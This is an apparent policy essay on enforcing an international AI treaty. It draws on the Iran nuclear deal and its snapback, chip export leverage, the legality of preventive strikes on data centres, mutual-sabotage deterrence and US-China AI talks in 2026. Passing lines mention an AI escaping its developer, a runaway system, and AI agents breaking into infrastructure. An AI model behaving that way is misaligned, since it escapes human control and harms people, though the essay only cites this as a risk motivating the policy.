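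In July 2015, Iran accepted limits in the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015), an agreement with Britain, China, France, Germany, Russia and the United States. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2015) and the same organisation's other summaries list the main ones:

| Limit | Duration |
|---|---|
| 6,104 centrifuges installed, of which 5,060 may enrich uranium | 10 years |
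| Less than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride or its equivalent, down from 10,000 kg | 15 years |
| Enrichment to 3.67% at most (a bomb takes about 90%) | 15 years |
| No enrichment at the underground Fordow plant | 15 years |

Iran also accepted the Additional Protocol, which gave inspectors wider access, and agreed to a procedure for settling disputes over access within 24 days. Arms Control Association (2021) considered it highly unlikely that Iran could remove traces of nuclear material from a site in that time. In return, the UN, the EU and the United States lifted their nuclear-related sanctions in January 2016, after the IAEA had certified that Iran had eliminated 98% of its uranium stockpile and removed more than 13,000 centrifuges, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

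In May 2018, President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement and began restoring American sanctions, although Iran was keeping to its limits. His officials continued to confirm Iran's compliance until May 2019. Iran then began exceeding the limits step by step. It stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021 and started enriching uranium to 60% that April.

### Turning the veto round

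Negotiators in 2015 knew that Russia or China might later veto new sanctions, so they designed a procedure, known as snapback, in which a veto would bring the old ones back. The Security Council adopted it unanimously in Resolution 2231, as United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015) records. It worked as follows:

1. A state taking part in the agreement told the Council that another participant had seriously failed to keep its commitments.
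2. Within 30 days, the Council had to vote on a resolution to *continue* the sanctions relief.
3. If that resolution failed, even because of a single veto, the old sanctions applied again.

The United States tried to use the procedure in August 2020, two years after leaving the agreement. It argued in a letter (United Nations, 2020) that it was still a participant because Resolution 2231 named it as one. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members disagreed, and the Council took no action. An AI treaty with a similar procedure should specify whether a state that leaves keeps the right to start it.

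Britain, France and Germany had a better claim, since they had never left the Iran nuclear deal. They gave notice on 28 August 2025, 51 days before Resolution 2231 was due to expire. On 19 September, a resolution to continue the sanctions relief got four votes, from Russia, China, Algeria and Pakistan. It needed nine (Mishra, 2025, *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*), so it failed without a veto. The nine votes against it would have been just enough to pass new sanctions under the ordinary rule, but Russia or China could have vetoed those sanctions.

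A week later, the Council rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal to extend the deadline by six months, again with four votes in favour and nine against. The sanctions returned on 27 September.

Russia told the Council that there were no legal, political or procedural reasons for the snapback. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* reports that China blamed the crisis on the American withdrawal, which it said had left Iran no choice but to reduce its compliance. Critics also argued that the three European states had skipped the agreement's own dispute procedure. The Europeans replied that they had opened that procedure in January 2020 and that Resolution 2231 required only a notification. The resolution's text supports them on the notification, but China fairly pointed out that the United States had stopped meeting its commitments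 first.

The reversed veto restored the UN sanctions on Iran on paper, but it couldn't make the states that objected apply them. Russia's delegate declared that "there has been no snapback and there will be no snapback", according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan*. China, the main buyer of Iranian oil, doesn't recognise the sanctions, which makes them much weaker. When the IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, addressed the Council on Iran in autumn 2026, Russia and China voted against even adopting the agenda, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*. They lost because the veto doesn't apply to procedural votes.

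### The strikes and the inspectors

Israel and the United States had already bombed Iran's nuclear sites by the time of the snapback. On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance because it had not explained uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began its attack the next day, and the United States bombed Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan on 22 June. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. Many lawyers dispute the legality of the strikes.

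The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60% just before the attack. That would be enough for ten nuclear weapons if enriched further, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The agency believes that more than 200 kg of it remains at one site, but has not been able to verify this. It also knows very little about a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due there the next day, but the bombing prevented the visit. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) reports that the IAEA still doesn't know the plant's exact location.

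The agency withdrew its inspectors in late June 2025 for their safety, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. The two sides agreed in September on how to resume cooperation, and by November inspectors were back at several sites that the strikes had not hit. A new war began on 28 February 2026. AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026) says this war also hit nuclear facilities, while The Times of Israel's *US, European powers press Iran to end ‘stonewalling’ on nuclear site inspections* (2026) says the United States and Israel have launched no major strikes on nuclear sites since June 2025. Both reports can be true if the later damage was minor.

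In September 2026, the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council, almost 15 months after the non-compliance finding. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called this "an exercise in futility" because of the Russian and Chinese vetoes.

As of November 2026, inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant since February. The IAEA said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material, but this does not prove that Iran had a bomb programme. Russia, China and Iran said full inspections could resume only after hostilities and threats ended and Iran received guarantees against further attack, according to Vestnik Kavkaza's *Moscow, Tehran, Beijing name condition for IAEA operations resumption in Iran*.

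### What each method achieved

Sanctions alone did not stop enrichment. Iran expanded its programme under UN sanctions before 2015 and again under American sanctions after 2018. By June 2025 its total stock of enriched uranium was almost 9.9 tonnes, about the level before the 2015 agreement. Sanctions probably helped produce that agreement, because their removal was Iran's main gain from it. Other causes included a new Iranian president in 2013 and American acceptance of some enrichment. The effect of the 2025 snapback of UN sanctions is almost impossible to isolate because a war began five months later.

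The agreement's limits produced the largest verified reduction. Iran made the cuts in exchange for sanctions relief, not because of inspections. Inspectors made it possible for rivals to believe the cuts were real and, as in North Korea, measured what the state was doing at its declared sites. Even in June 2025, after Iran had restricted their access, they could estimate its most sensitive stock to a tenth of a kilogram.

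Bombing disabled Iran's known plants within two weeks, far faster than sanctions ever worked. But outsiders also lost most of what they knew about where the enriched uranium was. Iran had declared its fourth plant one day before the attack. Another government could reasonably respond by revealing less about its own sites, and one that hid AI chips would be even harder to monitor than Iran.

### Thirty days against a training run

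A 30-day procedure is far too slow to stop a training run that is already under way. In that time, a few hundred H100s could reach the MIRI draft's ceiling, and larger clusters could go far beyond it (costs are at 2025 prices):

| Size of run | H100s needed to finish in 30 days | Cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP (the draft's ceiling) | 390 | $12 million |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,900 | $120 million |
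| 10²⁶ FLOP | 39,000 | $1.2 billion |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 390,000 | $12 billion |

Snapback could still influence a government deciding whether to build a large AI programme, because it would have to expect years of penalties. But the threat works only if the host has something to lose. A new AI treaty would also have no existing sanctions to restore, unlike Resolution 2231.

Drafters could create something similar with export permissions that expire. Each party could import AI chips for three months at a time, and the permission would lapse unless the treaty's council voted to renew it. If an ally of the refusing state blocked the vote, it would cut off that state's chips instead of shielding it from the penalty. The council would need to decide renewals by majority, since otherwise one hostile member could cut off a state that had done nothing wrong.

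### How much leverage chips provide

Outsiders have leverage over the supply of advanced chips that they never had over Iran's uranium. Iran could mine uranium and build centrifuges at home, so sanctions had to work indirectly, by hurting its oil exports and banks. Advanced AI chips depend on a few companies. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits, and Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the leading AI chips. The governments of a few supplier countries could therefore cut off a host quickly, without asking the Security Council. They could also bar their companies from servicing machines already sold.

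Like a moratorium on production, however, a supply ban leaves existing chips running. If chips last four years and the host bought them at a steady rate, three quarters of its stock would still be working a year into the ban. A host could probably find 390 chips among its old ones or smuggle them in, but it would have much more trouble assembling 390,000. Denying chips is therefore a poor way to enforce the draft's low ceiling, but it could keep many countries from the largest runs. Scher and colleagues think a country might need a decade or more to build AI infrastructure if the world dismantled its chips and factories, but that it could break out much sooner under their draft, which leaves these in place.

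Supplier states also have to keep their commitments to hosts that comply. A host that obeys every order but still loses its chips in an unrelated trade dispute has the same grievance as Iran after 2018 and little reason to obey the next order.

The leverage is weakest against a host with its own chip industry. China has been developing one under American export controls since 2022. Huawei's Ascend 910C, which Chinese factories can make without ASML's most advanced machines, has roughly four fifths of an H100's rated speed. About 490 of them could reach the draft's ceiling in 30 days, so a ban on foreign chips would not stop a run near that ceiling. Estimates of China's output vary, and its chips may be too few or too unreliable for the largest runs. Each new ban also gives Chinese companies another reason to replace foreign suppliers.

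China can also retaliate. In October 2025, it announced wider export controls on rare earths, a group of metals that electronics and weapons makers need, and then suspended them for a year after a deal with the United States. If the United States were the host that refused, Taiwan would have to withhold chips, South Korea memory, or the Netherlands chipmaking machines, and all three rely on American military protection. The two countries with most of the world's frontier AI are therefore the hardest to pressure through supply. Short of force, the strongest response either has to the other's refusal may be a threat to resume its own training. That threat could deter a refusal, but carrying it out would restart the race.

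## Using force as a last resort

A government that can't persuade a host state with sanctions or chip bans may consider sabotaging or bombing that state's data centres. Article XII of the MIRI draft would permit this as "Protective Actions", which it presents as self-defence. The self-defence claim is weak because a training run is not an armed attack and the people in charge of it may not intend one.

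### What Article XII permits

Any party may act against another party, a non-party or a company on credible evidence that it "is conducting or imminently intends to conduct" work aimed at superintelligence in breach of the draft's limits. The draft presumes that any unauthorised development above those limits has this aim. That presumption is a reasonable basis for an inspection but a poor one for an air strike, because it would often be wrong. MIRI cites an estimate that by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the draft's ceiling. None of them was superintelligent.

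Milder steps such as sanctions normally come first, but a party may skip them in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". The draft defines neither term. Since a large cluster could reach the training limit in little more than a day, an attacker could call almost any large run an emergency. Drafters could confine the exception to cases where the run would finish, or the weights would leave the site, before the Executive Council could meet.

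The permitted means are cyber sabotage, seizure of chip clusters, military action against AI hardware, and disabling facilities that directly enable AI development. These all target equipment, but the list is open-ended. A drafter should add that researchers are never targets, since Israel's June 2025 attack on Iran targeted nuclear scientists as well as buildings.

The treaty requires parties to limit harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". The laws of war are stricter. They allow attacks only on military objectives, and a commercial data centre that trains a general-purpose model might not be one. They also forbid an attack whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The treaty can't lower these standards, so the clause should simply refer to them.

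Other clauses are more careful. Article XII bans permanent occupation and the use of an operation as a pretext for regime change or taking resources. The attacker must also publish its purpose, the activities and assets it is targeting, and its conditions for stopping, either at the start or as soon as security permits. This would improve on current practice. Article 51 of the UN Charter requires states to report acts of self-defence to the Security Council immediately. The United States reported its strikes of 22 June 2025 on Iran five days later, in the US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 June 2025*. It stated its objective of destroying Iran's enrichment capacity but gave no conditions for stopping, and it reserved the right to act again.

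Article XII requires an operation to end when the coalition certifies that the forbidden activity has stopped, when the host verifiably gives up or destroys its chips, or when the attacker decides that the threat has passed. The Executive Council then reviews whether the operation was necessary, proportionate and properly targeted. But either the United States or China could veto a certificate that would end its own operation, or a finding that it had acted wrongly.

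An earlier version of the treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, handled the review better. It accompanied the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its Council had 15 members, decided most matters by majority, and reported its reviews to a conference of all the parties. The draft acknowledges that its drafters are "not well-versed in international law", but a later drafter should still restore the majority vote, at least for reviews, and exclude the attacker from voting.

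### Self-defence against a training run

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". In the *Nicaragua* case, the International Court of Justice reserved the term "armed attack" for the gravest uses of force and held that even arming rebels in another country falls short. Training a model involves no force. If a host state later used the model to wreck another country's power stations, the damage might be serious enough to count as an armed attack, but the attack would be that operation, not the earlier training.

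Many lawyers think a state may act slightly earlier, and they usually start from the *Caroline* affair. In December 1837, British forces crossed the Niagara River from Canada, seized an American steamboat that was supplying Canadian rebels, set it on fire and let it drift towards the falls. At least one American died. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, wrote in 1841 that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". It also had to show that it had used no more force than that need required. Britain accepted the standard and claimed to have met it.

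Lawyers disagree about whether this older right survived the Charter. Article 51 calls self-defence "inherent", and Karnavas, in *The Israeli Strike on Iran*, quotes Judge Stephen Schwebel's dissent in *Nicaragua*, which denied that the article had eliminated the customary right. On the other side, Mary Ellen O'Connell of Notre Dame Law School holds that a pre-emptive strike is always unlawful without Security Council authorisation, as the International Bar Association's *Airstrikes on Iran* reports. The law professor Marko Milanovic sorts the field into three positions, according to Middle East Eye, and they give different answers for AI:

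| When a state may use force | Training run that has harmed nobody | Host about to launch a devastating attack with a finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Only after an armed attack has begun | Unlawful | Unlawful until the attack begins |
| When an armed attack is imminent | Unlawful | Lawful if nothing milder would stop it |
| When a hostile state is gaining the means to attack | Arguably lawful | Lawful if nothing milder would stop it |

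Few states or lawyers accept the third position, usually called preventive self-defence. Terry Gill, an emeritus professor of military law in Amsterdam, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025) that it would make self-defence almost the same as preventive war. Article XII still depends on this position, because the draft is meant to stop a system before anyone can use it.

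Even the preventive position fits AI badly, because it assumes a hostile state that may one day choose to attack. Scher and colleagues mainly fear an accident, in which an AI escapes from a developer who meant no harm. Middle East Eye describes an imminent attack as one where there is clear evidence that the other state intends to strike and little time to prevent it. A reckless developer might leave very little time, but it doesn't intend to strike. The plea of necessity suits accidents better, but it can't excuse aggression.

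Supporters of an early strike can fairly argue that timing matters more for AI than for most weapons, because bombing a data centre won't destroy copies of a finished model held elsewhere. Some lawyers similarly argue that a state may act against a nuclear threat in the "last window of opportunity". Gill would still require persuasive evidence that the adversary could launch a serious attack in the foreseeable future, that it had taken concrete steps towards one, and that nothing else would prevent it. A half-finished training run might meet the last condition, but it is not by itself a concrete step towards an attack.

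Cyber sabotage needs the same justification if it counts as force. Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet, a cyberweapon that the United States and Israel reportedly built and that destroyed many Iranian centrifuges around 2010. The *Tallinn Manual* (2013), a study of how international law applies to cyber warfare, treated Stuxnet as a use of force because it damaged equipment, but only some of the experts who wrote it thought Stuxnet amounted to an armed attack. If sabotage amounts to an armed attack, the host may defend itself by force.

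### What the parties can promise one another

Under Article XII, parties agree not to treat a "measured" Protective Action as provocation or aggression, and not to respond with sanctions or reprisals. States can lawfully give up some responses by treaty. If the United States disabled an illegal cluster in a third country that had joined the treaty, China could be bound not to punish the United States, which would make a wider conflict less likely. The promise is much less useful between attacker and target, because a government whose data centre has just been destroyed will say that the attack wasn't measured.

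The parties cannot impose any of this on a non-party. In a post on the forum LessWrong, MIRI says that states outside the agreement would face the same escalation as members, from sanctions to cyber operations to the seizure or disabling of hardware. But a non-party may treat a strike as an armed attack, defend itself and ask its allies for help, and other governments may call the strike aggression. The coalition can't solve this by declaring a new exception to the ban on force. Gill points out that because the ban is peremptory, an overwhelming majority of the international community would have to accept the exception, and he considers that very unlikely.

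The draft could also lead other parties to break international law. Article I requires them to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" against superintelligence projects in non-party states. Under the UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression, a state commits aggression if it lets another use its territory to attack a third. A party that opened its airfields to the bombers could therefore commit aggression itself. The duty to assist should cover only measures that are lawful under the Charter.

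### Why the draft states the threat openly

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that similar agreements often leave threats of force implicit. They make the threat explicit because they see deterrence as central to the agreement and think it works better if everybody understands the incentives. This also lets them describe when force is acceptable, which they hope will limit abuse. They add that no agreement could prevent a party from taking action it thought necessary for its own security.

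The argument about abuse is good if someone other than the attacker controls the review. Without a treaty, an attacking state writes its own justification, but Article XII requires it to name its targets and commit to stopping.

The argument about deterrence is more doubtful. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025), by a member of the same team, argues that deterrence alone can't prevent superintelligence, because some powerful actors believe too strongly in winning the race, or others will at least fear that such actors exist. It compares the agreement to a wartime alliance such as the one against Nazi Germany, which had to defeat its enemy. On this view, an open threat would still influence cautious governments, but the coalition would have to carry it out against the most determined ones.

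An open threat may also be unlawful, because the Charter bans threats of force as well as its use. The International Court of Justice said in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons that threatening force is illegal if using it would be. If bombing a non-party's data centre would be illegal, a treaty in which the parties declare that they are ready to do so could breach the Charter before anyone attacks.

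Scher and colleagues also cite precedents for Article XII, including Stuxnet, the 1998 bombing of Iraq and the June 2025 strikes on Iran. These show that governments sometimes use force to stop a weapons programme, but they are poor evidence that the law allows it, since the legality of both bombing campaigns is disputed.

### The strike on Osirak

Israel's attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor is a clearer test of the law, because the Security Council ruled on it. On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed the French-supplied reactor, which stood near Baghdad and was close to completion. Israel argued that Iraq would use the reactor to make nuclear weapons, and that Israel had to act before it started running because a later strike could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad. This "last window" argument resembles the one for stopping a training run before the weights exist.

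In Resolution 487, adopted unanimously on 19 June, the Security Council strongly condemned Israel's attack as a clear violation of the Charter and said that Iraq was entitled to redress. The United States voted in favour. But the Council imposed no sanctions on Israel, which went on to make the policy behind the attack a standing principle. According to The Jewish Independent, this policy, known as the Begin Doctrine, commits Israel to preventing openly hostile governments from getting nuclear weapons.

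Israel's 2007 bombing of a suspected reactor in Syria drew little public protest, partly because both governments kept quiet about it. Gill warns against reading this silence as legal approval. Israel did not claim a new right to destroy weapons programmes at the time, and few other states have endorsed one since.

Researchers disagree about whether the Osirak strike slowed Iraq down. It destroyed the reactor, and with it one possible source of plutonium. Dick Cheney, the American defence secretary during the 1991 Gulf War, later thanked the Israeli air force commander for making the war easier. But the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and that inspectors and French technicians would have made it difficult to divert material. In her account, Iraq had been drifting towards the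 ability to build a bomb without having firmly decided to build one. The attack convinced Saddam Hussein to commit to a bomb, and he started a secret uranium enrichment programme. By 1991, Iraq was close to being able to make a weapon.

Iraq's nuclear programme is well documented to have become secret after the strike on the Osirak reactor, though nobody can know what Iraq would have done with a working reactor. A government that lost a data centre would have the same reason to hide the next one. If no copy of the weights had left the site, a strike on AI chips could still cause a longer delay than the Osirak strike did, because a host that imports its chips depends on a few supplier countries. Iraq bought equipment from many suppliers and found another route to a bomb.

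### The legal case for the 2025 strikes on Iran

By June 2025, Iran had fired hundreds of missiles at Israel, threatened to destroy it, and was enriching uranium far beyond the level power stations need. The legal case for a preventive strike will rarely have stronger facts behind it. Israel's supporters made two main arguments for striking Iran.

The first was that an Iranian attack was imminent. *Assessing the Legality of Israel's Action Against Iran Under International Law*, a Lieber Institute article by another lawyer, argues that imminence depends on context, so a state facing weapons of mass destruction need not wait until the last moment to act. It relies on Israeli intelligence that Iran was planning to attack.

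In Just Security's *A New War or a New Stage in an Ongoing War*, the law professors Amichai Cohen and Yuval Shany agree that international law gives no right of preventive self-defence. But they argue that Israel and Iran were already at war, because Iran backed armed groups that had been attacking Israel since October 2023 and the two states had struck each other directly in 2024. If so, Israel did not need a new armed attack to justify each operation. Its strikes still had to be necessary and proportionate, but it could respond to a growing danger earlier than a state at peace. Cohen and Shany also reject the objection that bombing might fail to end the nuclear programme. They argue that a state has a right to defend itself even when it is unlikely to succeed, and give the example of Poland's right to resist Germany in 1939.

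The United States relied on collective self-defence, arguing that it was helping Israel defend itself. The US Mission to the United Nations called Israel's attack the latest stage of an existing conflict and claimed that "peaceful measures were exhausted".

Critics denied that the conditions for using force had been met. Just Security summarises Milanovic's view that the strikes were almost certainly illegal, because Israel's stated aim was to prevent a future nuclear attack and it had produced no evidence that one was imminent. Even if missiles from Iran's allies amounted to a continuing attack, he could not see how bombing nuclear sites and killing military leaders was a proportionate response. Iran's responsibility for those allies is also in doubt. Zipperstein and Tucker, in *The Legality of Operation “Rising Lion”*, set out the likely defence that Iran gave Hamas money, arms and training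 but did not control its attack of October 2023. Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025) reports that commentators thought the American letter did not adequately show that an attack was imminent or that Iran controlled the attackers. A group of international lawyers called the strikes aggression in a petition on Völkerrechtsblog.

The timing of Israel's attack further weakened the claim that force was a last resort. In its *Letter dated 30 June 2025*, Iran's Mission to the United Nations pointed out that a new round of talks with the United States was due on 15 June, two days after Israel attacked. It also asked what safeguards are for if states may bomb the sites that inspectors are monitoring. The Mission was unconvincing when it claimed that Israel had not been the victim of an Iranian armed attack, since Iran had fired missiles at Israel in 2024. Its claim that the IAEA had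 established no breach of Iran's safeguards duties was also unconvincing, because the agency's Board had just found Iran in non-compliance.

The critics have the better case on preventive self-defence, which even Cohen and Shany reject. The claim of an ongoing war is more plausible for Israel, but it weakens as time passes without fighting. McBrien (2026) reports in *U.S. Submits Article 51 Letter on 'Operation Epic Fury' to UNSC* that after the United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, the American government again claimed self-defence and the defence of Israel. A later article in Just Security argues that a ceasefire had ended the earlier fighting, so the second attack needed its own justification. In the American letter, Waltz (2026), the ambassador to the UN, called the June 2025 strikes "crippling" but still listed Iran's nuclear programme among the threats. As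 in 2025, the United States said that Iran had refused to negotiate in good faith. An attacker can easily make this claim, so a treaty should let a neutral body decide whether milder measures have failed.

Few of the arguments for these strikes would help a state that wanted to bomb an AI project. The United States and China are not at war, so neither could describe an attack on the other's data centres as a new phase of existing fighting. The attacker would have to claim preventive self-defence instead, which most lawyers rejected even when the target was a government that had threatened to wipe out its enemy.

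An illegal strike may still escape serious punishment. Gill suggests that other states have sometimes tolerated unlawful force when negotiation had almost no chance and the attacker used no more force than the emergency required, as with the American naval blockade of Cuba in 1962 and NATO's bombing over Kosovo in 1999. He doubts that the 2025 strikes met those conditions. The limits in Article XII could help an attacker win such tolerance, which is probably the most they can do when the target has not joined the treaty.

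### Mutual sabotage without a treaty

Some strategists think the threat of sabotage could restrain AI development without any treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after nuclear mutual assured destruction. They argue that a state racing towards superintelligence threatens its rivals because it could lose control of the AI and endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate everyone else. They expect rivals to disable the project, first by covert sabotage and then, if necessary, by open cyberattacks or bombing. Governments that foresee this response should be deterred from racing ahead.

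*Against racing to AGI* (2025) finds some merit in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), because mutual deterrence, unlike a race, would slow both sides down. MAIM also needs no signatures, inspectors or agreement on who sits on a council. But it is a prediction about what states will do and gives them no legal right to do it, so all the objections to preventive force still apply.

Detection is a serious weakness of MAIM. Under mutual assured destruction, a government knows when a nuclear attack has hit it, but under MAIM it has to judge from outside how close a rival's project is to superintelligence. Satellites can find a large data centre but can't show what its chips are computing, and they may miss an important advance in training methods entirely. The rivals have also not agreed on which projects are forbidden, so one government could bomb what another considers ordinary commercial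 research. The MIRI draft's FLOP limits are crude, but under them each side at least knows what the other will treat as a violation, and inspectors can check many suspicions before anybody attacks.

The punishment may also be too small to deter. A nuclear attacker risks losing its cities, while a government caught racing might lose only a data centre. Even a large cluster of chips is a small loss for a state that hopes to gain a decisive advantage over its rivals. It may build several sites, hide some and protect the rest.

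Better protection of AI projects makes escalation more likely. If the projects became very hard to sabotage covertly or by cyberattack, deterrence would rest entirely on the threat of missile strikes, which *Against racing to AGI* describes as dangerously unstable. A government relying on that threat might also attack early, before its rival had finished moving its chips underground. Longterm Wiki's *MAIM (Mutually Assured AI Malfunction)* reports that critics at MIRI, the RAND Corporation and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy have also raised concerns about MAIM.

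These dangers are greatest where the host has nuclear weapons. Iraq, Syria and Iran had none when their nuclear sites were attacked in 1981, 2007 and 2025. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, before its first test, and decided against it. Today both the United States and China could answer a strike on their data centres with nuclear weapons, so each has reason to doubt that the other would carry out a threat to strike, whether made under MAIM or Article XII. Under a treaty, a wrongly accused government could at least invite inspectors in before the crisis led to a strike.

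## Getting states to join and keeping them in

Neither the United States nor China can safely force the other to halt an AI project, so a right of interruption will cover the two leading developers only if both accept it. Neither has much reason to stop alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the two countries stopped together but let everyone else continue, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

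The United States would give up the chance to extend its lead. American companies could keep using their existing models but couldn't train much better ones, and Scher and colleagues expect costs for industry and financial markets. China would give up its chance to overtake the United States, and it would have to let foreign monitors into the chip industry it is building partly to escape American control. Both countries would go without useful AI, risk leaking secrets to inspectors and let a rival delay projects that their armed forces may want. In return, each would get some assurance that the other had stopped too.

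### Two pictures of the race

Whether a government finds this exchange attractive depends on what it expects to gain by racing while its rival holds back. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show this with small tables. The numbers in the tables measure how much each government values an outcome, with the American value first.

If racing pays whatever the rival does, the situation is a prisoner's dilemma. The numbers here are only an illustration:

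| Prisoner's dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| United States races | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 12 by racing and 10 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better in both cases, and the same reasoning applies to China, so both race and each gets 1 instead of the 10 it would get if both held back.

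Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is really a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint as long as the other restrains itself. They use these values:

| Trust dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| United States races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A government that races alone now gets 2 instead of 12, and the other payoffs are unchanged. Each government therefore does best by matching the other. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable, because neither government gains by changing course alone.

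Katzke and Futerman argue that winning a race to superintelligence might be worth very little, even on the assumptions of people who want an American crash programme like the Manhattan Project. Those people assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. If so, a nuclear-armed rival that expected to lose its deterrent might attack the project before it was finished. An advantage that large would also require capabilities to grow extremely fast, leaving little time to learn how to control the system. Even a controlled superintelligence would let the few people in charge of it overpower their own country's democratic institutions.

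In a trust dilemma, a government needs only enough confidence that its rival will hold back. If *p* is the probability that China holds back, restraint is worth 10*p* to the United States and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Restraint is better if *p* is above 1/9, about 11%. Katzke and Futerman conclude that even verification that is far from perfect could support an agreement.

This result depends heavily on the payoffs chosen. Katzke and Futerman rate being left behind at 0, barely worse than a mutual race at 1. A government that saw domination by its rival as a catastrophe might rate being left behind at −20, and would then need to be about 72% confident before holding back.

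One of their own examples shows how a rational government could still choose to build a superintelligence. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of one it builds, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If it considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control of its own, it will go ahead. Inspections that brought the chance of China building one below 10% would change that decision.

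The argument is also weaker if AI strengthens a country gradually rather than giving it a sudden decisive advantage. A government could then gain from staying ahead, with no obvious point at which its rival would go to war, and its situation would be more like a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman accept that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, because military and civilian uses are so hard to tell apart. They are more hopeful about controlling superintelligence because they expect it to need a distinct project in very large data centres. But the most advanced models today come from companies that also serve ordinary customers, so there may be no separate project for an inspector to find.

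Katzke and Futerman think rational states would need little enforcement. This seems too optimistic, because a new leader may value the prize differently and a company may run ahead of its government. A working right of interruption could help by reducing the expected gain from cheating. In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose a state that races in secret gets 12 if it succeeds and 1 if others find and stop the project. Racing is then the better choice only if the chance of being stopped is below 2/11, about 18%. But if the cheating state can veto the inspection, that chance may be close to zero.

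### Government positions in 2026

American officials mostly talk as though they were in a prisoner's dilemma. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026, "We must stay ahead" (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). Trump said that "whoever wins SI wins", using his administration's name for AI, "super intelligence". He also said that he and Chinese leader Xi Jinping both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but he ruled out any that would destroy trillions of dollars of value. VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation".

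Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together against AI's safety risks and make sure AI always stays under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026), but this was not an offer to slow Chinese AI development.

The two governments have nevertheless started talking. After Trump's visit to China in May 2026, Beijing confirmed that they would hold a formal dialogue on AI, according to South China Morning Post (2026). In September they agreed to exchange views on risks and benefits and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes each side's statement. The American one refers to "super intelligence" and the Chinese one to AI, so the two sides have not agreed on a name for what a treaty would cover.

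An incident channel could be useful if, for example, an American company's AI agents broke into Chinese infrastructure and Washington had to persuade Beijing that it wasn't a deliberate attack. It could also carry a request to stop a runaway system, but the receiving government could refuse. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the investor Stephen Wu, who asks whether the text defines an "incident" and who would answer at each end. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, says in the same article that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

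Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that humans should be involved in any military decision that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. According to VOA, no written statement from the talks recorded this understanding. In November 2024, the White House had published an agreement between President Joe Biden and Xi that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The 2026 understanding covers more kinds of military decision, but outsiders cannot check its wording. It concerns how armed forces use AI and would not limit the size of a training run.

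Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI after the meeting, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details about their content or timing. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar, thinks the United States wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Bessent made a similar point in May, saying he did not think the two countries would be discussing AI if China were ahead, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. This makes a treaty awkward to negotiate, because it may be easiest to win support for a freeze in Washington while the United States leads, which is also when China has most reason to object.

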